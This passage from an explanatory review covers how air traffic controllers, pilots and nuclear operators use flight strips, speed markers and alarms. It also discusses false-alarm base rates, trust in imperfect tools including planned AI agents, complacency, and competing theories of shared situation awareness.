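Mackay proposed keeping the paper strips and connecting them to the computer. For *Reinventing the Familiar*, Mackay, Fayard and colleagues (1998) worked on this with the Paris team for nine months. They noticed that controllers wrote for different readers, and that the computer did not have to interpret most of what they wrote. A controller's reminder to themselves is useful even if no one reads it again, and a note to a colleague only has to be legible to that colleague. The computer has to decipher only a few entries, such as a new flight level, and the box each is written in narrows the possibilities to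 five or six.

In one prototype, a controller tapped a paper strip with a pen and the aircraft changed colour on the radar. The team disagreed about a version that also lit up the aircraft's route, because some thought students would stop memorising the routes. The designers settled on one tap for the aircraft and two for the route. In *An Augmented Stripboard for Air Traffic Control*, Médini and Mackay put resistors in the plastic strip holders so the board could detect where each strip lay.

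Paper strips can also get lost. Mackay heard of a busy student controller who stuffed a strip into a pocket and then spent several uncomfortable seconds wondering where it was. A tower controller told Mackay about a strip that fell to the floor when one controller threw it to another, who didn't notice at first. Such losses were apparently very rare, and the aircraft still appeared on the radar.

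### How markers on a dial take over part of the monitoring

Controllers still have to read a flight strip and think about it. The speed markers in the airliner cockpit that Hutchins studied require less thought. Pilots copy the safe speeds from a card to markers on their dials, and then only have to see whether the needle is near a marker, rather than recall a speed, read the dial and compare two numbers. Hutchins objects to calling the markers a memory aid, because they make the task easier without improving the pilots' memory.

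An orange marker on the airspeed indicator shows the target speed for the final approach. One pilot flies while the other watches the instruments and must call out whenever the speed is more than five knots off. The pilot flying is busy looking at other things and relies on hearing a callout such as "five knots fast". The base of the marker happens to be about ten knots wide, so if the needle points at any part of it, the speed is within five knots of the target and the monitoring pilot doesn't need to subtract. On a similar instrument in Boeing aircraft, the engineers chose the width to make the marker easy to find without hiding the scale, and had not anticipated this use.

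The pilots also use these records to check each other. One reads the speeds aloud and the other repeats them. Before landing, each compares the markers on both dials with the card. These checks would not catch a mistake in choosing the card, since the markers on both dials would be set to the same wrong speeds. But the card also shows the weight it applies to. Pilots normally post it a few inches below the display of the aircraft's actual weight, so either pilot can spot a mismatch at any time.

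Hutchins never saw a crew fail to set the speeds, though it occasionally happens and can be fatal. The markers make each check faster and easier, but the pilot still has to look at the dial.

### When strips became electronic

Mackay warned that replacing paper flight strips outright was likely to produce "dangerous, perhaps fatal, situations". American psychologists working with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) tested experimentally how important it is for controllers to handle strips, and reached a different conclusion.

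In a 1993 experiment, instructors at the FAA's academy controlled simulated traffic with strips that they were not allowed to move or write on. Compared with when they worked normally, they recalled the flights equally well, remembered to grant more of the pilots' requests, and granted them sooner. In *How Controllers Compensate for the Lack of Flight Progress Strips*, Albright, Truitt and colleagues (1996) then removed the strips entirely. Twenty controllers at the Atlanta centre each worked two 25-minute simulations, one with strips and one with only a notepad.

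Without strips, the controllers watched the radar for 19 minutes instead of 14. They called up flight plans on the computer 22 times on average, compared with 6, and took 35 seconds to grant a pilot's request instead of 24. Neither an expert's ratings of their performance nor their own ratings of workload differed significantly with and without strips. Eleven controllers preferred the notepad and nine preferred the strips. The experiments suggest that having the strips in view saves time, but writing on them and sorting them takes attention away from the traffic. This is evidence against the Lancaster finding about handling, at least for one person over a short session.

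But the Atlanta simulation did not test how strips help colleagues coordinate, because each controller worked without the colleague who would normally sit beside them. Four of the twenty controllers remarked on this. Durso, Batsakes and colleagues (2004), in *The Use of Flight Progress Strips While Working Live Traffic*, later found that some uses of strips varied with staffing and with how a team cooperated, which a test of people working alone would miss.

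Some researchers on a European project raised a similar objection, worrying that simulating a single desk would leave out the situations in which paper mattered most. The project was to compare paper strips, no strips, and Digistrip, a touch screen on which controllers could sort strips with a finger and write on them by hand. According to Potthast, the project stopped after a year, with one of its three simulations done, and the only reason given was a shortage of money after the attacks of September 2001 reduced air traffic.

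Control centres adopted electronic strips anyway. NATS, the British air traffic control company, began introducing them in its London Terminal Control room in 2017. NATS's *Making paper strips digital* (2017) explains that controllers would still enter by hand much of what they used to write on paper. Unlike paper, the new system would also compare the level the controller had authorised with the level the pilot had selected, and alert the controller if they differed.

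Digital strips would also let controllers make arrangements with each other on screen, reducing time-consuming telephone calls. NATS's *Replacing paper strips with digital* (2017) acknowledges the difficulty of making clear to everyone on screen what controllers have and have not agreed. Telephone calls made some of this clear automatically. Mackay noticed that planning controllers spoke for two listeners, the person on the line and the radar controller beside them. The radar controller cannot overhear an agreement made on screen.

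NATS was describing what it expected from a system it was still introducing. Huber, Gramlich and Grundgeiger studied controllers who already used digital strips every day, and knew of no earlier study that had checked the ethnographers' predictions of radical change. According to an abstract in the University of Würzburg's *PsyErgo auf der ACM CSCW 2020* (2020), controllers documented their instructions faster than on paper, but the load on the radio remained high. They still picked up unspoken information from the radio and combined it with cues from several displays, and their decisions sometimes went beyond the standard protocol.

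Controllers surveyed in *Initial Effect of Electronic Flight Strips on Air Traffic Controllers’ Performance* listed easier strip transfer and less noise among the benefits of electronic strips. They listed reduced teamwork and a loss of situation awareness (knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to come next) among the flaws. They took one to two weeks on average to adapt. The reduced noise may partly explain the reduced teamwork, since the controllers in Paris judged how busy the room was by its sound and listened for the strip printer to know that an aircraft was coming.

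The fatal situations that Mackay feared do not appear in any of this research. Both towers at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport, where Mackay had watched controllers use paper, had electronic strips by June 2019, according to CANSO's *Dutch air traffic controllers work with FREQUENTIS to implement electronic flight strips* (2019). Still, accidents caused by controllers are so rare that simulations, surveys and field studies of this size could easily miss a change in the risk. The best-supported conclusion is that controllers can work without paper, but the effect on teamwork remains poorly measured.

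### What colleagues need from a record

Flight strips and speed cards work as shared records partly because everyone involved can see them without asking. A controller can glance along the rack, and either pilot can look at the posted card. If each person had to open the same information on their own screen, nobody could assume that a colleague had seen it.

People also change these records through actions that others can notice, such as sliding a strip out of line or reading a speed aloud. The strips at Maastricht were on display like paper ones, but they sorted themselves, so a colleague could learn nothing from a strip's movement about what anyone had decided.

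Finally, colleagues can tell who made a change. In the British control room, they identified the author by the colour of the pen. At Athis-Mons, when a group of sectors was split between two desks, everyone understood that whoever picked up a strip became responsible for that aircraft. A computer can record the author of every entry more reliably than coloured ink. But knowing the author is useful largely because colleagues can ask that person for the reason, which is harder when a program made the entry.

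## How do operators monitor machines they cannot fully trust?

Operators can ask a colleague to explain a puzzling mark on a flight strip, but they must work out for themselves why an alarm has gone off. In a nuclear power station, they may do this repeatedly during a shift even when the reactor is running normally. In the 1990s, Randall Mumaw, Emilie Roth, Kim Vicente and Catherine Burns went into control rooms to study how operators do this.

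### Watching a nuclear plant on an ordinary day

The research began at two Canadian plants. One had an older control room with almost entirely hard-wired instruments, such as dials, and the other had a newer, slightly more computerised one. The team observed and interviewed operators during normal operation. Roth notes in *'Finishing the Interface Design'* that researchers understood normal operation less well than emergencies. Vicente and colleagues (2001), in *How do operators monitor a complex, dynamic work domain?*, added a third plant with a computer-based control room, where they watched eleven operators for about 88 hours.

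Roth considers monitoring a steady plant closer to problem-solving than to a test of vigilance. The common view had been that someone watches a quiet display and tries to stay alert for a rare signal. A control room has hundreds of indicators. *A Survey and Comparison of Human Monitoring of Complex Networks* (Su and Yurcik, 2005) reports that the team always found some component or instrument missing, broken, working imperfectly or under repair. An odd reading could therefore come from a fault in the plant, a fault in the instrument or a technician's work. Some alarms looked the same whether a component had failed or someone was repairing it.

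*There is more to monitoring a nuclear power plant than meets the eye* (Mumaw and colleagues, 2000) concludes that the hard part for operators is finding the few signals worth pursuing among the many that are normal or false.

Operators prepared to monitor the plant by finding out what to expect. They asked the outgoing shift about the state of the plant, read logs from the past several weeks, talked to colleagues out in the plant and walked round it. An operator who knows that a pump is under repair can disregard its alarm, and one who doubts an instrument can go and look at the equipment.

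Operators also changed the control room to suit the day's conditions. Roth describes them removing meaningless changes from the displays, creating information the designers had not intended, and making important information more noticeable. The team called this "finishing the design". Operators also made new indicators and alarms out of the equipment they had, and set up visible reminders.

Operators can adapt an alarm by changing its set point, the value at which it goes off. Suppose a relief valve leaks slightly, so that its discharge pipe runs hot and the alarm stays lit. Once the plant's managers have decided to keep the valve in service, the lit alarm gives the operators no new information, and it would look the same if the leak got worse. Raising the set point clears the alarm and lets it warn of a larger leak. But a colleague who hasn't heard about the change could take the unlit alarm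 as a sign that the valve is sound.

At the computer-based plant, Vicente and colleagues found many of the same strategies, but operators mostly carried them out differently. An earlier paper on the third plant, *More About Operator Monitoring under Normal Operations*, explains one difference. Operators in hard-wired rooms had to add to what the fixed instruments offered, while those with computer displays had more options than they could use and had to select what mattered at the time. Making that selection required more knowledge of the interface, as distinct from the plant. Operators also managed their workload so that it didn't exceed what they could handle.

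These studies are good evidence that monitoring is active work. They can't show how many faults the operators would have missed without their adaptations, or whether any of the adaptations hid a fault.

### Why a good alarm can be wrong most of the time

*Employing Eye Trackers to Reduce Nuisance Alarms* distinguishes two kinds of unhelpful alarm. A false alarm signals an emergency that isn't happening. A nuisance alarm is annoying because it ignores context, for instance when a measurement fluctuates slightly or when one piece of equipment sets off alarms on connected equipment. Either way, the operator has to investigate or dismiss an alarm that needed no action.

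Even an accurate monitor can produce mostly false alarms if real faults are rare. For example, a monitor might check a machine 100,000 times, with a fault present in 1 check in 1,000. If it detects 95 per cent of faults and raises a false alarm in 1 per cent of fault-free checks, it will produce 95 correct alarms and 999 false ones.

| | Fault present | No fault | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 95 | 999 | 1,094 |
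| No alarm | 5 | 98,901 | 98,906 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Only 95 of the 1,094 alarms, or about 9 per cent, are real. The share of real alarms is the fault rate times the detection rate, divided by the rate of all alarms. Here that is 0.00095 divided by 0.01094.

Detecting more faults would hardly raise the share of alarms that are real, which would still be only 9 per cent if the monitor caught every fault. Reducing the false alarm rate to 0.1 per cent would raise the share to 49 per cent, but with the same sensors the designer can usually do this only by requiring stronger evidence before the alarm sounds, which makes the monitor miss more faults. Designers in many industries accept many false alarms because a missed fault could be disastrous. Su and Yurcik describe a compromise, a display with three or four levels, such as "danger", "uncertain" and "safe", which experiments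 suggest people trust more than a display with two.

Many alarms in real systems are also false or redundant. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62 per cent of conflict alerts in en-route air traffic control were nuisances, as were 91 per cent of warnings that an aircraft was too low. They judged this partly by whether controllers responded, so some of the alerts they counted may have been real ones that controllers wrongly ignored. In *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024), experts reviewed 315 short-term conflict alerts from a West African system and judged 313 of them false. *Investigating Cognitive Load in Energy Network Control Rooms* cites Mumaw and colleagues as finding that more than half of alarms in nuclear plants were redundant.

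Alarms also arrive in bursts. *Alarm Processing Methods* (2003), from EPRI, the American electricity industry's research institute, notes that hundreds often occur in the first several minutes after a reactor shuts down unexpectedly, so operators need to know which to deal with first. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios*, tested 92 people, mostly chemical engineering students, on a simulated formaldehyde plant with 80 alarms. Participants whose alarms were not ranked by importance reacted more slowly and picked alarms by trial and error. Ranking didn't solve the whole problem. In the hardest scenario, a supervisor told participants to concentrate on the reactor alarm, but none managed to ignore the others.

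### What an operator knows that the alarm doesn't take into account

An operator who knows the circumstances of an alarm can judge much better whether it is real than one who knows only the average figures. Suppose that technicians are testing instruments during 5 per cent of the checks in the example, and that these tests cause 900 of the 999 false alarms. If real faults are spread evenly over time, about 5 of the 95 real alarms occur during tests. An alarm during a test then has about a 0.5 per cent chance of being real, while an alarm at any other time has a 48 per cent chance.

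An operator who knows about the tests can take the first alarm seriously and be sceptical of the second. But five real faults are among the alarms the operator has good reason to doubt, and a sceptical operator could miss them.

Carvalho, Santos and Vidal (2008), in *Human System Interface Design and Operators Cognitive Strategies*, observed five crews at a Brazilian nuclear plant for about 24 hours in total, during start-up and shutdown, and recorded one crew working with machines it could not fully trust. The test procedure for some instruments required a cold reactor, but the tests were scheduled for just after shutdown, and the supervisor let them go ahead. Alarms sounded constantly because the alarm system didn't adjust to the state of the plant. The automatic controls used the same signals and began blocking important systems, including one that removes heat from the reactor.

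The crew knew that the test was a likely cause of the stoppages, but they could not tell whether a real problem had caused any particular one. "We don't know if the stoppages occurred because of the test", the reactor operator said. The supervisor stopped the tests after two hours, tried again later, and gave up after another hour. Stopping the test was the only way of separating the two causes that worked.

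### Trust contours in air traffic control

Air traffic controllers also learn when to doubt their tools. As part of Project Bluebird, the ethnographers Procter and Rouncefield (2025, *Trustworthy AI*) studied how controllers do this. In the project, NATS, the University of Exeter and the Alan Turing Institute are developing AI agents to manage aircraft. Such agents take a series of actions toward a goal with little step-by-step instruction. To find out what controllers might need from an AI agent, the ethnographers looked at the tools controllers already had.

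The researchers observed controllers in two British operations rooms and trainees working in simulators. They also held discussions with 12 controllers and with instructors at a national training college. They recorded and transcribed these discussions, which lasted an hour on average, and looked for common themes.

Some tools predict where aircraft are heading and warn the controller if two may come too close. One controller said that when trying to let an aircraft climb, the tool showed a lot of potential conflicts, but "at least half" of the things it pointed out "were never conflicts". Controllers had to become good at recognising these false warnings. Another controller considered 90 per cent of what a tool did "spot on", but had learned to be careful in certain situations: "I've been caught out here before."

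Procter and Rouncefield don't name the tools, so these two opinions may be about different ones, but they could both be right about the same tool. In the example above, a monitor with a false alarm rate of 0.1 per cent gives the right answer in 99.9 per cent of its checks, yet about half of its alarms are false. A controller who judges the tool by everything it does will therefore rate it much more highly than one who judges it by its alarms.

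Procter and Rouncefield use the term "trust contours" for what controllers learn. A controller trusts a tool more in some situations than in others, much as the ground on a contour map is higher in some places than in others, and keeps revising this judgment with experience. For example, a controller who expects spurious conflicts when an aircraft climbs may have no such doubts about the tool at other times. A single rating of how much the controller trusts the tool would not show this difference.

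Controllers learn partly from colleagues. They work in a "watch", a group of controllers, assistants, engineers and other staff who follow the same shift pattern. One controller described watching which flight levels and shortcuts others used and then talking about why. This lets controllers learn from mistakes they haven't encountered themselves. If each controller encounters an error once a year, a watch with twenty controllers will encounter it about twenty times a year.

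A controller told the researchers that different watches had always interpreted information and used equipment in different ways. The researchers don't say whether some watches understood a tool's weaknesses better than others, but a group can probably pass on a mistaken belief as easily as a correct one.

The Brazilian study describes similar local knowledge. A reading began to swing during start-up, and the reactor operator stopped raising the power. An instrument technician recognised the pattern, since small variations could produce false values at very low water flow. The supervisor agreed to raise the power by 5 per cent, which would increase the flow, and see whether the swings stopped. This was a reasonable use of experience, but it meant raising a reactor's power based on a belief that an instrument was wrong.

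Procter and Rouncefield conclude that AI tools don't have to be perfectly dependable to be useful in air traffic control, provided controllers can recognise where the tools are unreliable. Their main evidence is that the work is safe even though the current tools are imperfect. This only partly supports the conclusion, because pilots, colleagues and generous distances between aircraft also keep traffic safe and may compensate when a controller misjudges a tool. The study reports what controllers believe about their tools and doesn't compare those beliefs with records of when the tools were right.

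### Do false alerts make people ignore real ones?

Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, come closer to such a comparison. They used radar tracks to determine whether each of 497 conflict alerts was true, whether an aircraft changed its path, and how quickly the controller responded. They found that 47 per cent were false, close to the controller's "at least half".

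A study of air traffic controllers found no "cry-wolf" effect, in which people who hear many false alerts stop responding to true ones. Facilities with more false alerts had no more missed or delayed responses to true alerts, and no more cases of aircraft getting too close to each other. Controllers often acted before the alert appeared.

In the laboratory study *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, student pilots did a tracking task, similar to steering an aircraft, while a display warned them of nearby traffic. As the warnings became less reliable, the pilots complied with them less, and their tracking improved. Ignoring some of the warnings was partly sensible, since it freed attention for tracking.

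The difference probably comes from the work each group was doing. Keeping aircraft apart is the controllers' main job, and they are already following the traffic on radar when an alert appears. They can check the alert against what they know, and sometimes they have already dealt with the problem. The students had another task, and responding to an alert took time away from it. Wickens and colleagues also compared existing facilities, so some other difference between the facilities could have hidden a small cry-wolf effect.

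Experienced staff in intensive care can be affected too. A nurse interviewed for *Mechanism, contributing factors, and coping strategies of alarm fatigue* admitted to silencing an alarm without checking it if the same one kept sounding for a patient who had been there for days. Another described a colleague who didn't notice in time that a patient's blood pressure had dropped, because her back was turned and someone had silenced the alarm. Staff resuscitated the patient, but the recovery was "less than ideal". The colleague had no equivalent of the radar picture in front of her, so with the alarm off, nothing drew her attention to the problem.

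### Trusting a machine that is usually right

Complacency is the opposite problem. An operator who relies on a machine that is nearly always right may stop checking it closely enough to notice when it is wrong. A related problem is automation bias, in which people give a decision aid's output too much weight. They may follow a wrong recommendation, or fail to act because the aid didn't prompt them.

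Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed experiments on complacency and automation bias and explained both in terms of attention. Complacency occurs when people have several things to do at once and their manual tasks compete with the automated one. They attend less to the task that the machine seems to be handling, which saves effort as long as the machine works. Parasuraman and Manzey found both effects in experts as well as novices, and found that simple practice or training did not remove them. Complacency is different from a loss of skill, since a complacent operator may know exactly how to handle a fault but not see it.

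The field studies and the complacency experiments mostly concern different errors, so their findings conflict less than they seem to. Controllers and nuclear operators apparently learn where their machines fail, while participants in experiments, even experts, keep missing failures. But Procter and Rouncefield's controllers were talking about false alarms, whereas complacency matters most when something is wrong and no alert appears.

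Operators get far more practice with false alarms than with missed faults. Each alarm prompts the operator to look, and the operator usually finds out soon afterwards whether there was a real problem. A missed fault gives no prompt, so the operator learns of it only by spotting it some other way or when the consequences appear. In the worked example, operators would meet 999 false alarms and only 5 missed faults. They could learn in detail when the monitor raises false alarms and still know almost nothing about when it misses a fault. The same operator could therefore reasonably doubt the monitor's alarms and still be complacent when it raises none.

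At the Brazilian plant, water was leaking from an auxiliary tank, and a low level could have shut the reactor down automatically. The control room had no alarm for the tank's level, only a chart recorder on an auxiliary panel. A field operator walking round the plant noticed the leak and telephoned the control room, where the operators checked the recorder and discussed whether they could refill the tank.

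The walks that Mumaw and colleagues recorded protect against this kind of gap, as does the controllers' habit of following the traffic themselves. But both depend on people still doing some of the monitoring independently of the machine. If a future tool took over separating aircraft and left controllers to supervise it alongside other duties, their work would become much more like the experiments. Controllers' success with today's alerts would then be weak evidence that they would notice the new tool's mistakes.

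The field studies don't rule out complacency in today's control rooms either. An observer can see a controller dismiss an alert, but if the controller and the tool both miss a conflict that resolves itself, the observer will probably miss it too. Researchers could measure this by searching recorded traffic for such conflicts, as Wickens and colleagues did for alerts.

### When the software changes

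Trust contours are knowledge of how a tool has behaved. An update to an AI system can make that knowledge wrong, even if the system becomes more accurate on average. Procter and Rouncefield describe controllers continually adjusting their trust, but didn't study what happens after an update.

The worked example shows how an update can reduce false alarms and still be dangerous. Suppose it removes all 900 false alarms that occurred during instrument tests but adds 300 at other times. False alarms fall from 999 to 399, which an engineer would count as a large improvement. But the chance that an alarm outside a test is real drops from 48 to 18 per cent. During tests, all five remaining alarms are real, and an operator who has learned to dismiss alarms during tests will dismiss them.

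Operators would quickly discover the extra false alarms because they would keep seeing them. They would take much longer to notice the change during tests, because it involves few alarms and they have stopped investigating those. Telling them that the new version is "more accurate" is therefore not much use. They need to know in which situations it now behaves differently, whether for better or worse.

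Procter and Rouncefield recommend training controllers in the strengths and weaknesses of AI agents, and making the agents' behaviour clear enough for controllers to relate it to the circumstances. These measures would also help after an update if the training were repeated. Repeat training would be harder to arrange for a system that keeps learning while in use, because there would be no set date on which to warn staff of a change.

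People who don't yet know a tool's strengths and weaknesses may accept or reject it as a whole. In the formaldehyde experiment, one group had written procedures on screen and an AI system that suggested what to do. They had one hour of training and one hour of scenarios. Many preferred the procedures, and some turned to the AI only when they were short of time. When the two seemed to conflict, participants stopped using the AI. Amazu and colleagues attribute some of these conflicts to confusion from trying to follow both at once, so participants may have abandoned correct advice. Most were students in an unfamiliar control room, and experienced operators might have been more selective. But after a large update, experienced operators also have to work for a while with a tool whose weaknesses they don't yet know.

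## Is shared situation awareness in people's heads or in the whole system?

In a control room, one person seldom has complete situation awareness. On the Bakerloo Line, the Controller knew which trains were about to swap places, the assistant worked out what this meant for passengers, and the line diagram showed where the trains were. Followers of the American engineer Mica Endsley would look for awareness in the two people's heads. Other researchers attribute it to the people and the diagram together, and some ethnographers doubt that the word "awareness" explains anything. The choice between these views affects where an investigator looks after an accident and what a designer puts on a screen.

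### Endsley's three levels

The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a review for the US military, still uses Endsley's 1988 definition of situation awareness. Under that definition, a person perceives the elements of the environment, comprehends their meaning and projects their status into the near future. A Texas grid operator perceives by reading a frequency of 59.93 hertz, comprehends by realising that generation is falling short, and projects by expecting the batteries to respond at 59.85. An operator who reads the number correctly but blames a faulty meter has failed to comprehend it.

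Endsley excludes rules, procedures and general knowledge from situation awareness because they change little from hour to hour. For example, someone can understand engines thoroughly without knowing how much fuel a particular engine has.

Endsley and Jones (1997), in *Situation Awareness Information Dominance & Information Warfare*, extended the model to teams. Each member's goals determine what that person needs to know. Team situation awareness is the degree to which every member knows what their own job requires, so if a captain and a co-pilot both need a fact, it falls short when only the co-pilot knows it. Shared situation awareness is the degree to which their understanding matches on the items they both need. Endsley and Jones advise against sharing everything, because the irrelevant details would be noise.

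Researchers usually measure awareness with the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique. The experimenter freezes a simulation at a random moment, hides the displays, asks the operators questions at all three levels and compares their answers with the simulator's record. Suppose two grid operators take this test, one responsible for frequency and the other for power lines.

| Item | True state | Frequency operator | Lines operator |
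|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | 59.93 hertz and falling | Correct | Doesn't need it |
| Stations behind their targets | Two | Correct | Doesn't need it |
| Largest northern power station | About to shut down | About to shut down | Running normally |
| Main northern line | Out of service | In service | In service |
| Order to cut off customers | Not yet given | Not yet given | Not yet given |
| Repair crew | On the eastern line | Doesn't need it | Correct |

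The frequency operator is right about four of the five items their job requires, and the lines operator is right about two of the four theirs requires. Three items are required for both jobs. The operators agree on two of these, so their shared awareness is two-thirds by the definition, but they are both right about only one of the three.

Endsley and Jones consider agreement on something false the most dangerous state. When two people are wrong in the same way, they have no disagreement that might lead them to check, so nothing prompts them until an outside event does, such as an alarm warning a fighter crew of a mountain they thought was somewhere else. A team's score for shared awareness can therefore rise because one member has passed on a mistake. In the incident near Peckham Rye, the service controller passed on a mistake by presenting a guess about the train's position as fact.

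The National Academies cite a review by Endsley that found 47 studies in which situation awareness predicted performance. That is substantial support, but the count excludes any studies that looked for this connection and didn't find it. Operators' skill may also explain some of the connection, by improving both their awareness and their performance.

The method has practical limits too. Senaratne, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Dynamic Situational Awareness in Human Robot Teams*, point out that researchers can't stop real work at random moments, and that a question may lead people to focus more on its subject afterwards. Hiding the displays also affects what the test measures. Pilots who rely on markers around a dial might answer badly when the dial is hidden but fly well when they can see it.

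### Awareness spread across people and tools

The rival account, distributed situation awareness, starts from the whole system. Stanton, Stewart and colleagues, in *Distributed situation awareness in dynamic systems*, illustrate it with a fire. A handheld gas analyser measures a toxic gas and shows that the level has passed a threshold. The firefighter carrying it reads the display, judges the danger and decides to leave. The incident commander sees the firefighter pause in the doorway, concludes that the crew is at risk and orders everyone back to the vehicles.

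The commander never learns the gas reading and doesn't need it. The three hold different but compatible information, and the display and the pause connect them. Paul Salmon, Neville Stanton and Kristie Young call such exchanges "transactions". In their example of a level crossing, the drivers, the train crew and the signs each hold part of the information needed for the crossing to work safely.

Stanton and colleagues also developed a way to draw this distribution. They studied the operations room of a Type 23 frigate, using simulators at HMS Dryad, a Royal Navy school. An observer sat behind one officer at a time, plugged into the console to hear the radio exchanges, and noted gestures and written messages. The analysis then had three steps:

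1. The analyst interviews an expert about the decisions in a mission. Questions include what the goals were, what information was available and what would have changed the decision.
2. The analyst reduces the answers to "knowledge objects", the things people have to detect, classify or manipulate. When the expert explained that the plan depends on the nature of the threat, the available intelligence and climatic conditions, the researchers kept "threat", "intelligence" and "weather".
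3. The analyst joins the objects with labelled links, such as "platform has weapons", and marks which of them are active in each phase of the mission.

The frigate's network had 64 objects. Stanton and colleagues treated the twelve with at least five links each as the core. Five of these twelve were active while the crew identified targets, compared with ten while the crew engaged them. Stanton and colleagues suggested that workload may rise with the number of active objects, but they had not tested this.

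Such a diagram shows the knowledge a system needs in each phase and, if colour-coded, which people and tools use it. But the frigate network came from interviewing an expert, and Stanton and colleagues describe it as the "ideal" collection of knowledge for the mission. It doesn't record what anyone in the room knew at a given moment. To find a failure, an analyst would have to compare it with what people said, saw and did.

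In the grid example, suppose a wall display correctly shows the northern line as out of service. The analyst would draw "power station feeds northern line", mark both objects as needed by both operators, and look for the connections that should have kept the operators informed. The analyst would find that the frequency operator's knowledge of the shutdown never reached the other desk, and that neither operator took in the display. In the freeze test, the same two gaps would appear only as wrong answers.

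### Endsley's reply

Endsley's *Situation Awareness Misconceptions and Misunderstandings* (2015) argues that critics of the three-level model have misunderstood it. Endsley accepts that people get their awareness from displays, computers and other tools, but denies that the tools have any: "Inanimate objects do not have 'awareness'". Endsley adds that if awareness belonged to the system, it would seem to be enough for someone or something in the system to have the necessary information.

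Stanton and colleagues require each person's view to be sufficient for that person's work, and they consider the links between people and tools more important than the individual pieces. Judging a system only by the information it holds as a whole would be a serious flaw, because the two operators and the wall display together have the right answers to all six questions, yet the grid control room is heading for trouble. Both sides would say that the lines operator needed to know about the shutdown and didn't.

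Much of the remaining dispute is about what "awareness" means. Stanton and colleagues attribute awareness to a gas analyser "at least in the sense" that it holds information relevant to the situation, while Endsley would call it a source of awareness. They agree on what the analyser does and how the firefighter must use it, so no experiment could show who is right.

Endsley and Jones disagree with Stanton and colleagues about what helps a team, and experiments could settle that. Endsley and Jones emphasise shared mental models, or similar understandings of how things work, which let colleagues draw the same conclusion from the same data without discussing it. They cite a finding that better aircrews communicated less. Stanton and colleagues emphasise knowing who is likely to have which information. They expect that making people explain their mental models to each other could add delay and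 draw attention to things that don't matter. Researchers could train some pairs of operators in each other's jobs and other pairs in who is likely to have which information, then give them all the same emergencies. Endsley and Jones would expect training in each other's jobs to help more, particularly where both operators have to anticipate the same event.

Thinking alike has a drawback, however. Endsley and Jones quote another researcher, Duffy, who asks why a team should have several people if they all have very similar mental models. Endsley and Jones reply that the models need to be similar only where one person's actions affect another's work.

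### Does the word explain anything?

In *The Problem with 'Awareness'*, Kjeld Schmidt (2002) objected that the word "awareness" names many different practices and explains none of them. This objection applies to both accounts. He was introducing a special issue of the main journal on computer-supported cooperative work, where "awareness" had become a standard term. Some programmers had even called software "collaboration aware" if it registered the presence and actions of separate users, which is a property of a program and not a skill people use at work.

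The Bakerloo assistant made the announcement after overhearing the call to the driver, knowing about the day's disruption and working out what it meant for the platforms. Saying that the assistant "was aware of the Controller's decision" adds very little to this explanation. Heath and colleagues, whose study of how people make things noticeable to one another appeared in the same issue, kept the word "awareness" but used it for something people do.

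The objection is especially strong for accident reports. The psychologist John Flach warned in 1995 against treating situation awareness as an objective cause of events. If an investigator writes that a crew crashed because it lost situation awareness, and the only evidence for the loss is the crash, the explanation is circular.

It is weaker against a freeze test, because the evidence is separate from the outcome. An operator's wrong answer about the northern line comes before any accident and may help predict one. Researchers can also use the test on an operator who sits silently in front of a screen, with no talk or gestures for an ethnographer to study.

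### One wrong location in a traffic centre

*Construction of Shared Situational Awareness in Traffic Management* (Jones, Beach and colleagues, 2021) describes a case to which all three accounts can be applied. (The lead author, Ridley Jones, is not the Jones who wrote with Endsley.) Four of the researchers each spent about four hours a week during April and May 2019 in the traffic management centre of a large American city. They also interviewed 11 people, seven of them operators. Two operators usually work together, using about 250 street cameras and a wall that shows 36 video streams at once. They listen to the emergency services' radio, send out public messages and ask other agencies to act.

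During a busy hour in the study, an operator called Harun took a phone call from someone who had conflicting information about where an incident was. Harun first wondered whether a message to city executives had contained a mistake, but the error was in the public travellers' map, where Harun had entered the camera's location instead of the incident's. The two can differ because the best view is often from a camera a block or two away. Harun also discovered that updating the map sent the caller an email. Afterwards, Harun and a senior colleague, Todd, were careful to call out and verify what they were doing.

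Endsley and Jones's account fits the discovery of the error well. The location was a shared requirement, and the error came to light because the caller's picture differed from Harun's. But the episode doesn't show whether Harun misunderstood where the incident was or knew the right intersection and typed the wrong one. A freeze test a minute earlier could have shown which it was.

The fault is easier to locate with the distributed account. The camera's label was correct for the camera, and the map correctly displayed what Harun had entered. The error arose when Harun copied the label into the map, and it reached the caller through an email link that Harun didn't know about. A designer could prevent a repeat, whatever Harun had been thinking, by giving the map separate fields for the incident's position and the camera's.

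Neither account explains much about the repair. Harun asked how the caller got the information, worked back to the map, and said the next steps aloud so Todd could check them. An ethnomethodologist would study these actions, which a newcomer would also need to learn.

In another episode, the operators watched a car burning in a car park. Incidents off the road don't normally concern them, so a fixed list of requirements might have left it out. But the operators knew that fire crews block at least one lane when they respond. Jones and colleagues argue that operators have to decide what counts as a "situation" before they can be aware of one. Endsley's model can account for this, since foreseeing a blocked lane is projection, but only if the analyst's list includes what other agencies are likely to do.

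Operators also had to know what their tools couldn't show. When leaves covered part of a camera's view, for instance, they inferred a blockage from the traffic on either side. Jones and colleagues call this knowledge a "tool schema". It resembles air traffic controllers' trust contours, and it complicates a model that starts with perception, because operators need it to perceive anything reliably.

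Much of the operators' work was making other people aware of the situation. They arranged the camera wall mainly for visitors, such as managers who wanted a quick summary. They deliberately kept some public messages vague because only the fire department was supposed to give details of medical hazards. This fits both Endsley's and Stanton's views, since neither thinks everyone should know everything.

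The study can't show which account is right, because observers see messages and actions far more easily than they see knowledge. This favours explanations based on communication. The operators themselves used the term "situational awareness" for good work, which counts somewhat against dropping it. Todd explained it as listening to the scanner, checking the video feeds and making sure that road signs no longer warned of a cleared crash. These are all practices, much as one would expect from Schmidt's objection. Stanton, Salmon and colleagues (2017) conclude in *State-Of-Science* that no single approach fits every problem, and the example of the wrong location supports this conclusion.

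### When a team member is an AI

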